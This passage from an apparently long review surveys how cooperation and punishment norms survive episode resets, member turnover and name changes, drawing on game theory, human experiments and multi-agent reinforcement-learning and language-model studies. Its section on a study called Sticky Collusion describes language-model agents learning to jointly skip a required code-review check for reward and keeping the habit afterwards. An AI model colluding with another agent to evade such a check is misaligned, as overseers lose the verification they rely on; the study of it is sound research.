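Meulemans and colleagues also used a larger environment, CleanUp-lite, a two-player game similar to the cleaning game described earlier. No new apples appear once its 20-cell grid has three patches of pollution. A player can zap the other from up to two cells away, with a 90% chance of freezing the target for five steps. Agents trained with COALA-PG led naive partners to clean more and zap less. The COALA-PG agents did less of the cleaning themselves, but their naive partners still earned more than those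 paired with agents trained by the other methods. When learning-aware agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped even less.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to influence others across resets, but weaker evidence that it learns to enforce a norm. Zaps may have become rare because the threat was enough, or because the agents stopped using them to keep a rival away from the apples.

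### Learning about a partner within one episode

All these methods need one agent that learns quickly and another that takes advantage of how it learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent can do both. It adapts quickly during an episode through its short-term memory and slowly between episodes through its weights.

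The agents are sequence models, networks that process the whole history of an episode to choose the next move. They play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against a scripted player. The scripted player has five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents are not told who they face, so they must work it out from the partner's moves.

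Weis and colleagues trained agents either with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, or with a new algorithm in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and favours moves with higher predicted rewards. Agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with each other. Neither algorithm included any assumption about how partners learn.

Two changes to the design led to mutual defection instead. One was removing the scripted players. The other was telling agents at the start of each episode either a scripted partner's exact probabilities or that the partner was another learner. Either change meant agents no longer needed to work out an unknown partner's strategy and adjust to it. Identification did help people cooperate in the experiment at Purdue, but those students could connect a partner with its past behaviour, while these agents learned only what type of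 partner they had.

To explain the cooperation, Weis and colleagues recreated it in stages. They first trained an agent only against scripted players, and it learned to find the best reply to each one within an episode. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because a partner that adapts to get more reward will cooperate if defecting brings less. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative.

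The extortion strategy described above shows why. If both players use it, a defection by either leads to another, and eventually both defect for good and earn 1 a round. Each player's best reply to the other's extortion is to cooperate throughout, which earns it 1.43 a round. If both do this, each earns 2. An agent that never adjusted to its partner would be safe from extortion, but its partner would have no reason to reward it for cooperating.

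The process is not fully reliable, since some pairs trained with A2C began to cooperate in the final stage and later returned to mutual defection. The number of rounds was also fixed, and Weis and colleagues relied on their networks being too small to exploit the last one. A more capable agent might learn to count the rounds and defect in the last one, and cooperation could then break down in earlier rounds too.

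### Knowing how to punish but not whom

The agents in the mixed pool start every episode knowing nothing about their partner, yet they cooperate. Their weights contain a disposition to test a partner, respond to its defections and adjust to its responses. A reset erases their knowledge of who defected in the last episode but keeps this disposition. The weights could store information about a particular individual only if that individual looked the same in every episode and the agent met it often enough to learn the information in training.

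A learned disposition can survive even when an agent's policy is reset. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network, DUOS, that adjusts an agent's policy after each match using only the agent's own experience. The policy starts from random weights at the beginning of each series of matches, but DUOS stays the same. DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament of five games, and Lee and colleagues report behaviour consistent with opponent shaping. DUOS also cooperated with copies of itself, which is less surprising because the researchers credited both copies with the average of their rewards during training.

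How much the lost knowledge matters depends on the length of an episode. For example, suppose a player always defects against a partner using tit for tat, with 200 rounds in total and the same payoffs as before. The partner forgets everything at each reset and starts by cooperating again.

| Rounds per episode | Defector's total | Partner's total | Each player's total if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
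| 200 | 202 | 199 | 400 |
| 10 | 240 | 180 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | 400 |

The partner is equally willing to punish in every row, but the defector exploits it once per episode before it can respond. With ten-round episodes, constant defection still scores much lower than cooperation. With two-round episodes the two score the same, and with one-round episodes the partner never gets to respond. A partner that remembered the defector could defect from the first round of each episode and avoid the repeated loss.

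*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied language models in a similar position. In each episode, every pair in a group of five agents played a prisoner's dilemma that they knew would last ten rounds. The models' weights stayed fixed. Agents could read anonymized moves from earlier episodes, so they knew how others had behaved in general but not whether they had met their current partner before.

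In some groups, two of the five agents had instructions to keep cooperating, to retaliate only briefly, if at all, against defection, and then to try cooperating again. Jung and colleagues compared the other agents' behavior with and without these "resilient cooperators". Among three reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, the other agents cooperated about 9 percentage points more when resilient cooperators were present. Among two instruction-tuned models, which are not trained to do this, they cooperated about 10 points less. The comparison cannot show whether the effect came from the record of earlier episodes or from play within each match.

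The models also differed in their tendency to punish. In separate 30-round matches against scripted partners, Qwen3-8B was 93 percentage points less likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated, while Llama-3.1-8B was 28 points more likely to. Each match began with an empty history, so these tendencies must have come from the models' training and the standard prompt. All five models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

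Qwen's written reasoning sometimes contained the same mistake that discouraged A from fining C: it treated the partner's probability of cooperating, p, as fixed, regardless of Qwen's own moves. With the payoffs in these matches, cooperating earns 3p in a single round and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is always more. Jung and colleagues then added a one-sentence reminder to the prompt that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The same sentence had almost no effect on Llama. Where such a reminder works, an operator can include it in the prompt each time the agent restarts.

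In another test, Jung and colleagues gave models information about specific partners, which a general reminder lacks. Before one-round games, each model saw its partner's recent moves and a reputation score from −5 to 5. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more. The models had never met these partners, so they could tell them apart only by using records that someone else had kept.

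## What happens when members of the group are replaced

Replacing members changes who is in the group, whereas an episode reset brings back the same agents with the same weights. A newcomer may have learned different habits elsewhere, and it doesn't know what this group punishes or who has offended unless someone tells it. Whether the norm survives depends on how many members leave at once, what they pass on and how readily newcomers adapt.

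### Cooperation among members who will leave

A member that will soon leave has few future payoffs to lose, but the organisation may go on indefinitely. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) showed that an ongoing organisation gives people with finite careers more reason to cooperate than a one-off game would. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proved a folk theorem for such groups. If members stay long enough and overlap for long enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that benefits them all.

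In *Working and Shirking*, Dickson and Shepsle model a group that produces a public good while its members age and leave. Suppose the group has one young, one middle-aged and one old member. After each period the old member leaves and a new young one arrives. A member who works loses 2.2 and gives 1 to each of the three members, including itself. If all three work, each gains 3 − 2.2 = 0.8. But a worker gets back only 1 of the 2.2 it gives up, so in any single period it does better to shirk.

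In its last period, an old member gets 2 by shirking while the others work and 0.8 by joining them. Nobody can punish it after it has gone, so a norm that required it to work would fail in every period. Dickson and Shepsle solve this with a norm that excuses the old. The young and middle-aged work, and if either shirks, everyone stops working for good. Each member then gets −0.2 in its first period, −0.2 in its second and 2 in its third, or 1.6 in total. The longer members stay, the smaller the share of the group that is excused. If members stayed for ten periods and only the oldest shirked, nine in ten would be working at any time.

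This arrangement works only if members leave at different times. If all three arrived and left together, cooperation would unravel backwards from their shared last period. The same would happen among software agents that knew their operator would replace them all at a set time. Replacing them without warning would only lower the probability that their interaction continues.

Punishers also need an incentive, because refusing to cooperate with an offender can hurt them too. Compensating them without also benefiting the offender is difficult. Kandori's solution relies on turnover, with the punishers waiting until the offender has left and then enjoying a period of higher payoffs together.

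Universal shirking is also an equilibrium here, as in the games described earlier. Even the cooperative arrangement puts the whole burden on newer members, much as dues do. Cremer showed that an organisation can do best by giving its youngest workers the hardest tasks. An agent that left and returned under a new name would have to start again as a new member.

### Newcomers who know nothing of the past

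So far every newcomer has known the group's history. Now suppose newcomers don't know it and always work in their first period, while anyone who has seen a member shirk stops working. The table shows what a member can expect over the rest of its stay.

| Member's age | Works when due | Shirks, and newcomers know | Shirks, and newcomers don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 1.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle-aged | 1.8 | 1 | 2 |

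The threat works only if newcomers know about the offence. If they don't, a member that shirks from the start gets 1 from the middle-aged worker in its first period, then 1 from each of the next two newcomers. Each newcomer learns about the shirking after one period, but by then another has arrived.

Lagunoff and Matsui (2004), in *Organizations and overlapping generations games*, studied whether messages from departing members can replace the missing memory. In their model, each newcomer takes over a predecessor's position and relies on what the predecessor tells it. If sending a message lowers the sender's payoff at all, a departing member that cares only about itself has no reason to send one, so cooperation requires departing members to care about their successors. Cooperation becomes possible when the messages are public and either this loss is small enough or departing members care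 enough.

In these equilibria, the group sometimes punishes an offense long after both the offender and the victim have left. The punishment falls on the offender's successor, which did not commit the offense, but the prospect can still deter an offender that cares about its successor. It would not deter an artificial agent that gives no weight to rewards after its own replacement.

### Replacing people one at a time

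Experiments give the theory mixed support. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-member groups that lost one member at a time with groups that lost both at once. Newcomers to the staggered groups responded to what had happened before they arrived, as the cooperative equilibrium requires, but their response was too weak to raise cooperation much.

Duffy and Lafky (2015), in *Birth, death and public good provision*, found a clearer effect in groups of four playing a public goods game without punishment. Some groups kept the same members for 12 periods. Others lasted 36 periods, and a newcomer replaced one member every third period. No individual played for more than 12 periods, and newcomers received no information about earlier contributions.

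Contributions started at 49% of members' tokens in the fixed groups and 44% in the changing ones, then fell by about 2.9 percentage points a period in the fixed groups and about 0.7 in the changing ones. Newcomers were part of the reason for the slower decline. No matter when they joined, they expected contributions of around 50% and gave generously, because they hadn't seen contributions fall. Established members did not show a restart effect, which would have meant giving more when somebody new arrived, but their contributions fell more slowly over their stay than those of people in fixed groups.

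In their last three periods, members gave significantly less than the rest of their group, as the theory of the weak old member suggests. Average contributions in the eight groups with changing membership ranged from about 10% to 50%, so turnover did not guarantee cooperation.

Newcomers' ignorance helped these groups because the groups had no enforcement and their existing members had learned that everyone free-rides. Newcomers still arrived with ordinary optimism. In a group that depends on punishing past offenders, newcomers don't know who the offenders are, so offenders can exploit each newcomer in turn.

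Even people who know all the rules may fail to find a strategy that sustains cooperation across generations. *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* used a chain of players who each chose A or B once, and each choice affected the payoffs of both that player and the previous one. A player who chose A got 50 if the next player also chose A, and 15 if not. A player who chose B got 70 if the next player chose A, and 30 if not. Players could have sustained cooperation by choosing A only if the previous player had earned it, but they did not do so until the experimenters recommended such a strategy.

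### Norms handed down in the laboratory

Psychologists have also asked how long a norm lasts once the people who introduced it have gone. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961) used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. They formed small groups made up mostly of confederates, who publicly gave greatly exaggerated estimates of the movement, and the genuine participants went along with them. The experimenters then replaced the confederates one at a time with new participants, and kept replacing the longest-serving members after the last confederate had left.

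The exaggeration survived for several more replacements before estimates returned to normal. People who had never met a confederate were repeating a false estimate they had learned from others. But each generation also relied a little on what it saw, and nobody corrected those who gave lower estimates.

Such small departures add up. If each complete generation keeps 80% of the previous generation's exaggeration, about 33% remains after five generations and 11% after ten. If correction by older members raised the share kept to 98%, about 82% would remain after ten. A punishment norm includes such correction, so it could outlast a tradition that people only copy, provided newcomers learn to punish as well as obey.

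The later study *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* notes that participants in such experiments wanted to do well in front of others and to resolve an uncertain judgement, whereas the norms of actual groups usually matter to their members. The evidence therefore shows that an arbitrary practice can persist after its founders are replaced, but it reveals little about how long people would keep making sacrifices to enforce one.

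Departing members can also explain a practice to their replacements. In Schotter and Sopher (2003), *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Intergenerational Games*, each generation played a game for a set number of periods, advised its successors and then left the experiment. Word-of-mouth advice was a strong force in creating conventions and had much more influence than the record of earlier play alone, perhaps because newcomers could not tell from the record which parts of that play to repeat.

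Ananish Chaudhuri, Sara Graziano and Pushkar Maitra (2006) tested how advice from one generation of players to the next affected contributions in a public goods game. Some messages went only to the sender's immediate successor, some went to every member of the next generation, and some were also read aloud to everyone. The advice was mostly an appeal to contribute. When it was read aloud, so that everyone knew everyone else had heard it, people expected more from one another and contributed the most.

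These two experiments replaced a whole generation at once, which in theory is the worst case. Advice could make up for this because it reached the entire new group before play began. If the advice also told everyone that the group fines free-riders, no newcomer would need to find out by free-riding. But neither study tested whether advice leads successors to pay for punishment.

### Trained agents among strangers

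A reinforcement learner can't take advice unless its designers build in a way to receive it. When it joins a group, it brings a policy fitted to the partners it trained with. Training corrects an agent only in situations that arise, so if its partners always pass on the left, it gets no practice with partners who pass on the right. Two agents trained with different conventions can collide even if both conventions work equally well.

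Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, measured how well agents work with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a game in which agents share a cramped kitchen and deliver soup. Agents trained with a standard method, MAPPO, scored 18.49 with their usual partners and 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. They and their new partners blocked or bumped into each other 28% of the time. Training lowered the agents' score with unfamiliar partners by 9.81 points. Agents trained with a different learning rule, Disco103, scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, so the size of the problem depends partly on how agents learn.

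The agents in Overcooked failed even though they all had the same goal. In a social dilemma, misunderstanding can also misdirect punishment. If a group in the orchard has settled on planting blue berries, a newcomer from a group that planted red may get zapped even though it plants diligently, and it may zap its new neighbours for planting blue.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original Melting Pot, a test built to detect this kind of failure. Researchers can train their agents in one of its simulated worlds for as long as they like. They then fix the agents' weights and test the agents in the same world with others they have never encountered.

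In what Leibo and colleagues call resident mode, the trained agents are the majority and play with a few unfamiliar agents. If the group has a norm, this tests whether the norm survives a few newcomers. In visitor mode, the trained agents are the minority and must pick up the conventions of an established group. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent, which exposes agents that do well only because others do a different job.

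Researchers in the 2021 study trained several kinds of agent on 21 worlds and ran more than 80 tests. Many agents that scored well with their training partners did badly with strangers. The clearest failures came from agents rewarded for the whole group's success. In two of the games, these agents had learned only to cooperate, because their training partners never gave them a reason to do anything else, and defectors then exploited them. In the cleaning game, however, these agents were the only ones to do significantly better than random.

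A group can therefore look cooperative in training without being able to enforce cooperation. Earlier experiments showed that agents can also stop recognising free-riders once free-riding becomes rare. Including occasional defectors in the training population would give agents practice in responding to them, as scripted partners did in the experiments of Weis and colleagues. Melting Pot's scores measure reward, however, so a low score could mean that an agent failed to punish, punished the wrong behaviour or got in the way.

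### Generations of language-model agents

Language-model agents can inherit a strategy as text. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had 12 agents play a donor game, in which one agent decides how much of its resources to give another and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors had some information about how the recipient had treated others. After each generation, the six richest agents stayed and six new ones replaced the rest. The newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

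Over ten generations, results differed greatly between models. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o, all of which are now several versions out of date. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors pay to take resources away from the recipient, the Claude groups earned even more, but the other groups did not benefit. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

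The Claude results suggest that cooperation, and perhaps punishment, can survive partial turnover through written strategies. But the experiment kept the wealthier half of the group each time, so it combined turnover with selection. An agent that gave little and received a lot could stay and become a model for newcomers, while one that used its resources to punish others risked replacement. Keeping half the group and showing newcomers the best strategies also made it easier for strategies to carry over.

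### A habit that outlasts a partner

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) isolated the effect of replacement more precisely. It shows what happens to a shared practice, in this case breaking a rule together, when one of the two agents that developed it disappears. Neither agent punishes the other, so the experiment does not test a punishment norm.

In each episode, two language-model agents, Alice and Bob, each check a piece of code for bugs. They then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log, but messages are limited to 200 characters and the logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, so an agent that obeys the rule must reject every time. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is correct, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its own work is correct. Because the work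 is usually sound, agents usually earn more by accepting than by obeying the rule.

New pairs reject at first, then begin to accept from summaries after some rewarded episodes. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted, and saved a pair's full history at its second such episode. He then resumed copies of that history under different conditions, for example with the reward switched off or one agent replaced. Since the copies share a past, a consistent difference between them must come from the change. The study used 15 saved histories for each of three models and 1,325 runs in all.

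Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory, so the newcomer was the same model under the same name. The other agent kept its history and usually was not told of the change. The table shows the five episodes after the replacement.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward stopped:** verdicts in which the remaining agent accepted | 73% | 99% | 56% |
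| **Reward stopped:** verdicts in which the newcomer accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Reward continued:** runs in which collusion returned, one agent replaced | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| **Reward continued:** runs in which collusion returned, both replaced | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Without the reward, replacing one agent ended mutual acceptance, but the remaining agent largely kept its habit. With their original partners, the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent had accepted 88% of the time and the remaining Gemini agent 100%, but the newcomers moved both partway back towards the rule. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference, and it never mentioned the replacement in its 146 explanations of its verdicts.

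Newcomers never learned to break the rule from conversation alone. With the reward on, they rejected at first, then learned to accept. In two of the models, collusion returned faster when the newcomer joined an experienced agent than when a pair started fresh, largely because the experienced agent was already accepting and only the newcomer had to change. Fresh DeepSeek pairs colluded too quickly for the experiment to detect a difference. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

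With punishment norms too, a remaining member may go on following a group's practice after its partner has gone, and newcomers may need a reason to adopt the practice beyond seeing or hearing about it. A punisher could supply that reason by fining newcomers that exploit the group, so a punishment norm might pass to them more easily than this habit did. But the remaining agent lost nothing by accepting a summary once the reward had stopped, whereas punishers usually lose something each time they punish. The experiment gives no evidence that an agent would keep punishing at a loss.

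Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose distinguishing habit from enforcement by removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and seeing whether the behaviour continues. Cahyono's experiment comes close to this test when it stops rewards, because each agent's verdict had affected the other's earnings. Both original agents stayed in place and were told that rewards had ended, but pairs of the three models still colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, so their collusion had become a habit that no longer depended on the partner's rewards or punishments.

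### How much memory the habit needs

When Cahyono replaced both agents by wiping their memories and stopped the reward, no pair colluded again. He also deleted only parts of both agents' memories while stopping the reward without notice. The next table shows how often both agents still accepted.

| Deleted from both agents | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
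| **Nothing** | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| **Private reflections** | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| **Reasons for verdicts** | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| **Past messages** | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| **Everything** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek could rebuild the practice from almost any part of the record, while GPT-6-Luna needed the old messages. Operators therefore can't assume that a partial reset will remove a bad habit, or that keeping any one part of the record will preserve a good norm. These results concern rule-breaking, however, and may not apply to punishment in the same way.

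The content of the remembered episodes also mattered. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents could remember only their most recent episodes after the reward stopped. With a memory of two episodes, collusion ended at once. With a memory of five, it continued in 6 of the first 25 episodes and in none of the next 25, by which time every rewarded episode had dropped out of memory. Pairs with their full history colluded in 18 of 25 episodes in both periods. The agents thus kept colluding only while they could see that collusion had once been rewarded. By analogy, an agent that obeys because its context contains a record of an old fine might stop obeying when that record is no longer there, even if it has behaved well ever since.

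These results are limited because the agents kept full transcripts, which most deployed agents can't do indefinitely, and Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. The task also mattered. In a small trial with database searches instead of code, telling GPT-6-Luna pairs that the reward had ended cut their collusion to 1 episode in 25.

Cahyono also tested fines on agents that still had their original partners and rewards, deducting 10 points for each improper acceptance. When the fine appeared only as a lower reward, collusion continued in 66%, 100% and 98% of episodes in the three models. When a message also named the violation, collusion continued in 19%, 82% and 86%. Naming the violation reduced collusion in GPT-6-Luna far more than the fine alone did, which fits the earlier point that a language-model agent must receive a sanction as text it can connect with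 its conduct.

The fine was also weaker than it looks, because it only cancelled an agent's own gain from accepting sound work and didn't make rejecting it more profitable. If both agents' work was sound, an agent that accepted its partner's work earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 10 in the fine, while an agent that rejected it earned nothing. Each agent also earned 10 points when its partner correctly accepted its work, so two agents that both accepted ended with 10 points each, compared with none if both followed the rule.

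## Changing identity to escape punishment

An offender that abandons its name and returns under another looks like a new member but, unlike a real replacement, is the same agent. The earlier calculations showed that no punishment can deter an offender that is sure to escape this way if the others trust its new name as fully as the old one. A group can instead treat every newcomer badly for a while, so that an offender loses something each time it starts again.

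### How dues deter a returning offender

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; final journal version 2001) analyzes how much cooperation is possible when players can freely change their names, and how much is lost. In its model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each player stays for another round with probability δ, and newcomers replace those who leave for good, so a share 1 − δ of the players is new each round. Any player can freely take a new name between rounds. A public record shows what every name has done, but nothing links a player's new name to the old one.

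If names were permanent, a mild punishment would be enough to deter defection. Everyone would defect for one round against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round, and the offender would have to keep cooperating. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. With δ = 0.8, a player would gain 1 by defecting and then get 0 instead of 2 in the next round, an expected loss of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. But if players can change names freely, the offender can avoid this loss by returning as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

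Dues carry the same punishment over to a player's new name. Veterans, whose names already have a clean record, cooperate with one another, and so do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects. After its first round, the newcomer becomes a veteran too. If a player breaks these rules, others always defect against it while it keeps its name, so it does better to take a new one and start again as a newcomer. Being exploited for one round lowers its expected payoff by 1.6, which is more than the 1 it gains by defecting. The same threat keeps newcomers cooperating with veterans. A newcomer that defected against a veteran would get 1 instead of 0, but would then have to start again.

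1.6 is slightly too high because a returning offender sometimes meets another newcomer, which happens in a fifth of cases at δ = 0.8. Both newcomers then cooperate and get 2. A veteran would have exploited the newcomer and got 3, so the offender loses only 1. Its expected loss is 0.8 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 1.44.

Since 1.44 is still more than the gain of 1, Friedman and Resnick's strategy collects dues in only some rounds. Before each round, everyone sees the same random signal, which determines whether veterans exploit newcomers or cooperate with them. Collecting dues in about 69% of rounds (1/1.44) is just enough to deter defection.

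In practice, the dues imposed on newcomers take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending goods, but sent them to established buyers at once. Among people who traded playing cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope that the other would send one back.

### What honest newcomers pay

Honest newcomers face the same dues as returning offenders. At δ = 0.8, 32% of meetings pair a newcomer with a veteran (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If the veteran defects, the two players get 3 between them instead of 4. Collecting dues in every round would therefore lower the average payoff per round by 0.16. Collecting them in 69% of rounds lowers it by 0.11, from 2 to 1.89.

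A newcomer loses about 1.11 on average in its first round. It then plays an average of four more rounds, with a 14% chance in each of gaining an extra 1 by exploiting a later newcomer, so it can expect to recover half of the loss. A player that leaves after one round recovers nothing, so the dues are hardest on players that stay briefly.

Faster turnover increases the burden because more meetings involve a newcomer. Players with shorter futures also have less to lose by starting again, so the group must collect dues more often.

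| New players each round | δ | Meetings between a newcomer and a veteran | Rounds in which dues are needed | Average loss per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 10% | 54% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 18% | 58% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 32% | 69% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 42% | 84% | 0.18 |

At 40% turnover, a returning offender loses at most 0.96, so a single round of dues no longer deters defection, even if veterans always collect it. This could matter for software agents created for only one task, since they would be newcomers for much of the time they exist.

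Suspicion can also drive people away. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies who discovered an impostor among them. Many parents stopped posting. Members agreed to let a coordinator check that they really were parents of premature babies, and the atmosphere of suspicion put off some newcomers.

### Why mistakes make dues unavoidable

Exploiting players who have done nothing wrong seems wasteful, and a group whose members never made mistakes could avoid it. The group could trust all newcomers and threaten that if anyone defected even once, everyone would defect from then on. As in Kandori's anonymous population, a new name wouldn't protect the offender. Under a milder rule, veterans would exploit newcomers only in the round after somebody defected. This would deter everyone from defecting, so no newcomer would ever be exploited.

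Both arrangements fail if players sometimes defect by accident. If each player does so in 1% of rounds, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of at least one defection in any round, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to have one. The permanent threat would end cooperation almost immediately, and the gentler rule would require dues in nearly every round. A few malicious players would have the same effect.

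Setting the dues according to how many players defected in the previous round wouldn't deter anyone in a group of 10,000. Such a group would have about 100 accidental defections each round, usually give or take 10 or so, so one deliberate defection would hardly change the dues. Counting new names to see whether more had appeared than expected wouldn't work either, because Friedman and Resnick assume that players sometimes lose their names by accident, which makes the number of new names unpredictable. The group also can't excuse accidents, because every offender would then claim to have had one.

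Friedman and Resnick proved that, under these conditions, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than dues do. Veterans must expect to earn more than newcomers on average, by enough that nobody gains from defecting and starting again. The most efficient way to create this difference is for veterans to exploit newcomers, because the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, a combined loss of only 1. Giving newcomers low-stakes games until they have proved themselves is less efficient, because veterans who play those games also earn less.

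The theorem applies to large populations in which mistakes are rare and fewer than 30% of players leave each round. In a small group whose members hardly ever make mistakes, a deliberate defection would stand out, and the group might do better by charging dues only after a defection.

### Entry fees and names issued only once

A group could charge money for each new name instead. In the example, a returning offender would pay the fee with probability 0.8, so a fee worth 1.25 units would cancel its gain of 1. If the group shared the fees among its members, it would lose nothing overall, but members who left early wouldn't get their money back and others might stay just to collect a share of the fees.

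A single fee also can't suit both rich and poor. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy players who value money only a hundredth as much as the others do. Deterring them would take a fee of 125 units, but a poor player expects to earn only 10 during its time in the group (2 a round for five rounds), so it would never join. Gatta and colleagues analyse a deposit for markets of AI agents, which members forfeit only for misconduct. This is cheaper for honest members, but someone has to judge what counts as misconduct.

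Friedman and Resnick prefer names that an issuer gives each person only once per community. Members may still use ordinary names, but everyone defects against those who do, so choosing a once-only name commits a member to keeping their record. The group can then trust newcomers and return to the mild one-round punishment. This works even if members differ in wealth.

One objection to an issuer that checks people's identities is that it could reveal who is behind each name. A support group for people with AIDS, for example, could not function if members feared this. Friedman and Resnick answer the objection with a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, which they compare to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter inside, which the signer never reads.

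A person creates a pair of keys for the new name. They sign messages with the private key, and others check those signatures with the public key. The person disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number and sends it to the issuer in a request signed with their real identity. The issuer checks that this person has no name in the community yet and signs the disguised key. The person then removes the disguise, which leaves the public key with a valid signature from the issuer. Anyone can verify that the name is genuine, but the issuer doesn't know which name belongs to whom.

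The issuer might still guess who owns a name by noticing which one appears just after a request, so people should wait a random time before using theirs. Someone could also get several names by borrowing other people's identities. Each community must also decide how widely one name should apply. A cheater loses more if the name covers all online auctions than if it covers a single site, but the wider name also reveals more about what its owner does.

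Artificial agents pose a further problem because the scheme depends on telling one person from another. Existing systems do this with biometric data or evidence of people's social connections. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that neither works for AI agents, which have no body and which operators can copy at almost no cost. It suggests using technical fingerprints of the model, statements from the operator or deposits instead, but notes that no current standard can guarantee that two agents are distinct.

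### What sellers do when they can erase their ratings

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely tell who has changed names, so Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, created small markets with 288 students, half buyers and half sellers. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer and a seller each started with 10 units. The buyer could invest some of their units with the seller, the experimenter tripled the investment, and the seller chose how much to return. The buyer then rated the seller as good, neutral or bad. Partners changed every round, and genuine newcomers joined at several points.

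In some markets, sellers kept their ratings throughout. In others, sellers could erase their ratings before any round at no cost and appear as a "new player", just as real newcomers did. A third set of markets had no ratings.

| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average investment, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average profit on investments | 61% | 36% | 16% |
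| Buyers' earnings per round | 14.49 | 12.33 | 11.07 |
| Sellers' earnings per round | 19.58 | 19.67 | 19.25 |

Letting sellers erase their ratings lowered both trust and honesty, and only the buyers lost money as a result. Erasable ratings still seemed better than none, but this is less certain because the difference in investment was not statistically significant and the evidence on buyers' profits was mixed.

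Buyers invested less in new sellers when ratings could be erased, 4.88 on average compared with 7.38 when ratings were permanent. But sellers with one more bad rating than good ratings received only 3.29, so they could gain by erasing their ratings, and 86% of them did. As a result, 90% of the sellers who appeared to be new had erased a record. Buyers lost 10% on average when they invested in these returning sellers, but made a 40% profit with genuine newcomers.

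Cheating was profitable because the dues were too low. When sellers could erase their ratings, those with more bad ratings than good earned 20.74 a round, while those with more good ratings than bad earned 18.39. When ratings were permanent, the two groups earned about the same.

Wibral's buyers also had less reason to charge dues than the veterans in Friedman and Resnick's model. A veteran gains 1 by exploiting a newcomer, whereas a buyer who refuses to invest gains nothing and gives up a possible profit. If dues were high enough to stop dishonest sellers from returning, most new sellers would be honest, and each buyer would be tempted to trust them. Dues were also more wasteful in Wibral's game because each unit invested becomes three. When investment fell from 7.38 to 4.88, the buyer and seller together lost 5 units in every meeting with a new seller.

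Many sellers behaved well at first and cheated just before they changed names. Those who kept a name for two to five rounds usually gave buyers a profit early on and a loss in the last round. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found a similar pattern on eBay, where sellers received 44% more negative feedback shortly before they left.

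The requirements that newcomers must meet before they are trusted can also be too low for AI agents. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) examines a system that assigns tasks to agents partly by their reputation for related skills. An agent that had shed a bad record needed only eight episodes of work at one skill before the system sent it tasks requiring a different skill that it lacked. Some language models treat agents without a history better than proven cooperators, which would make a new identity an advantage.

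### Recognising offenders who return after a ban

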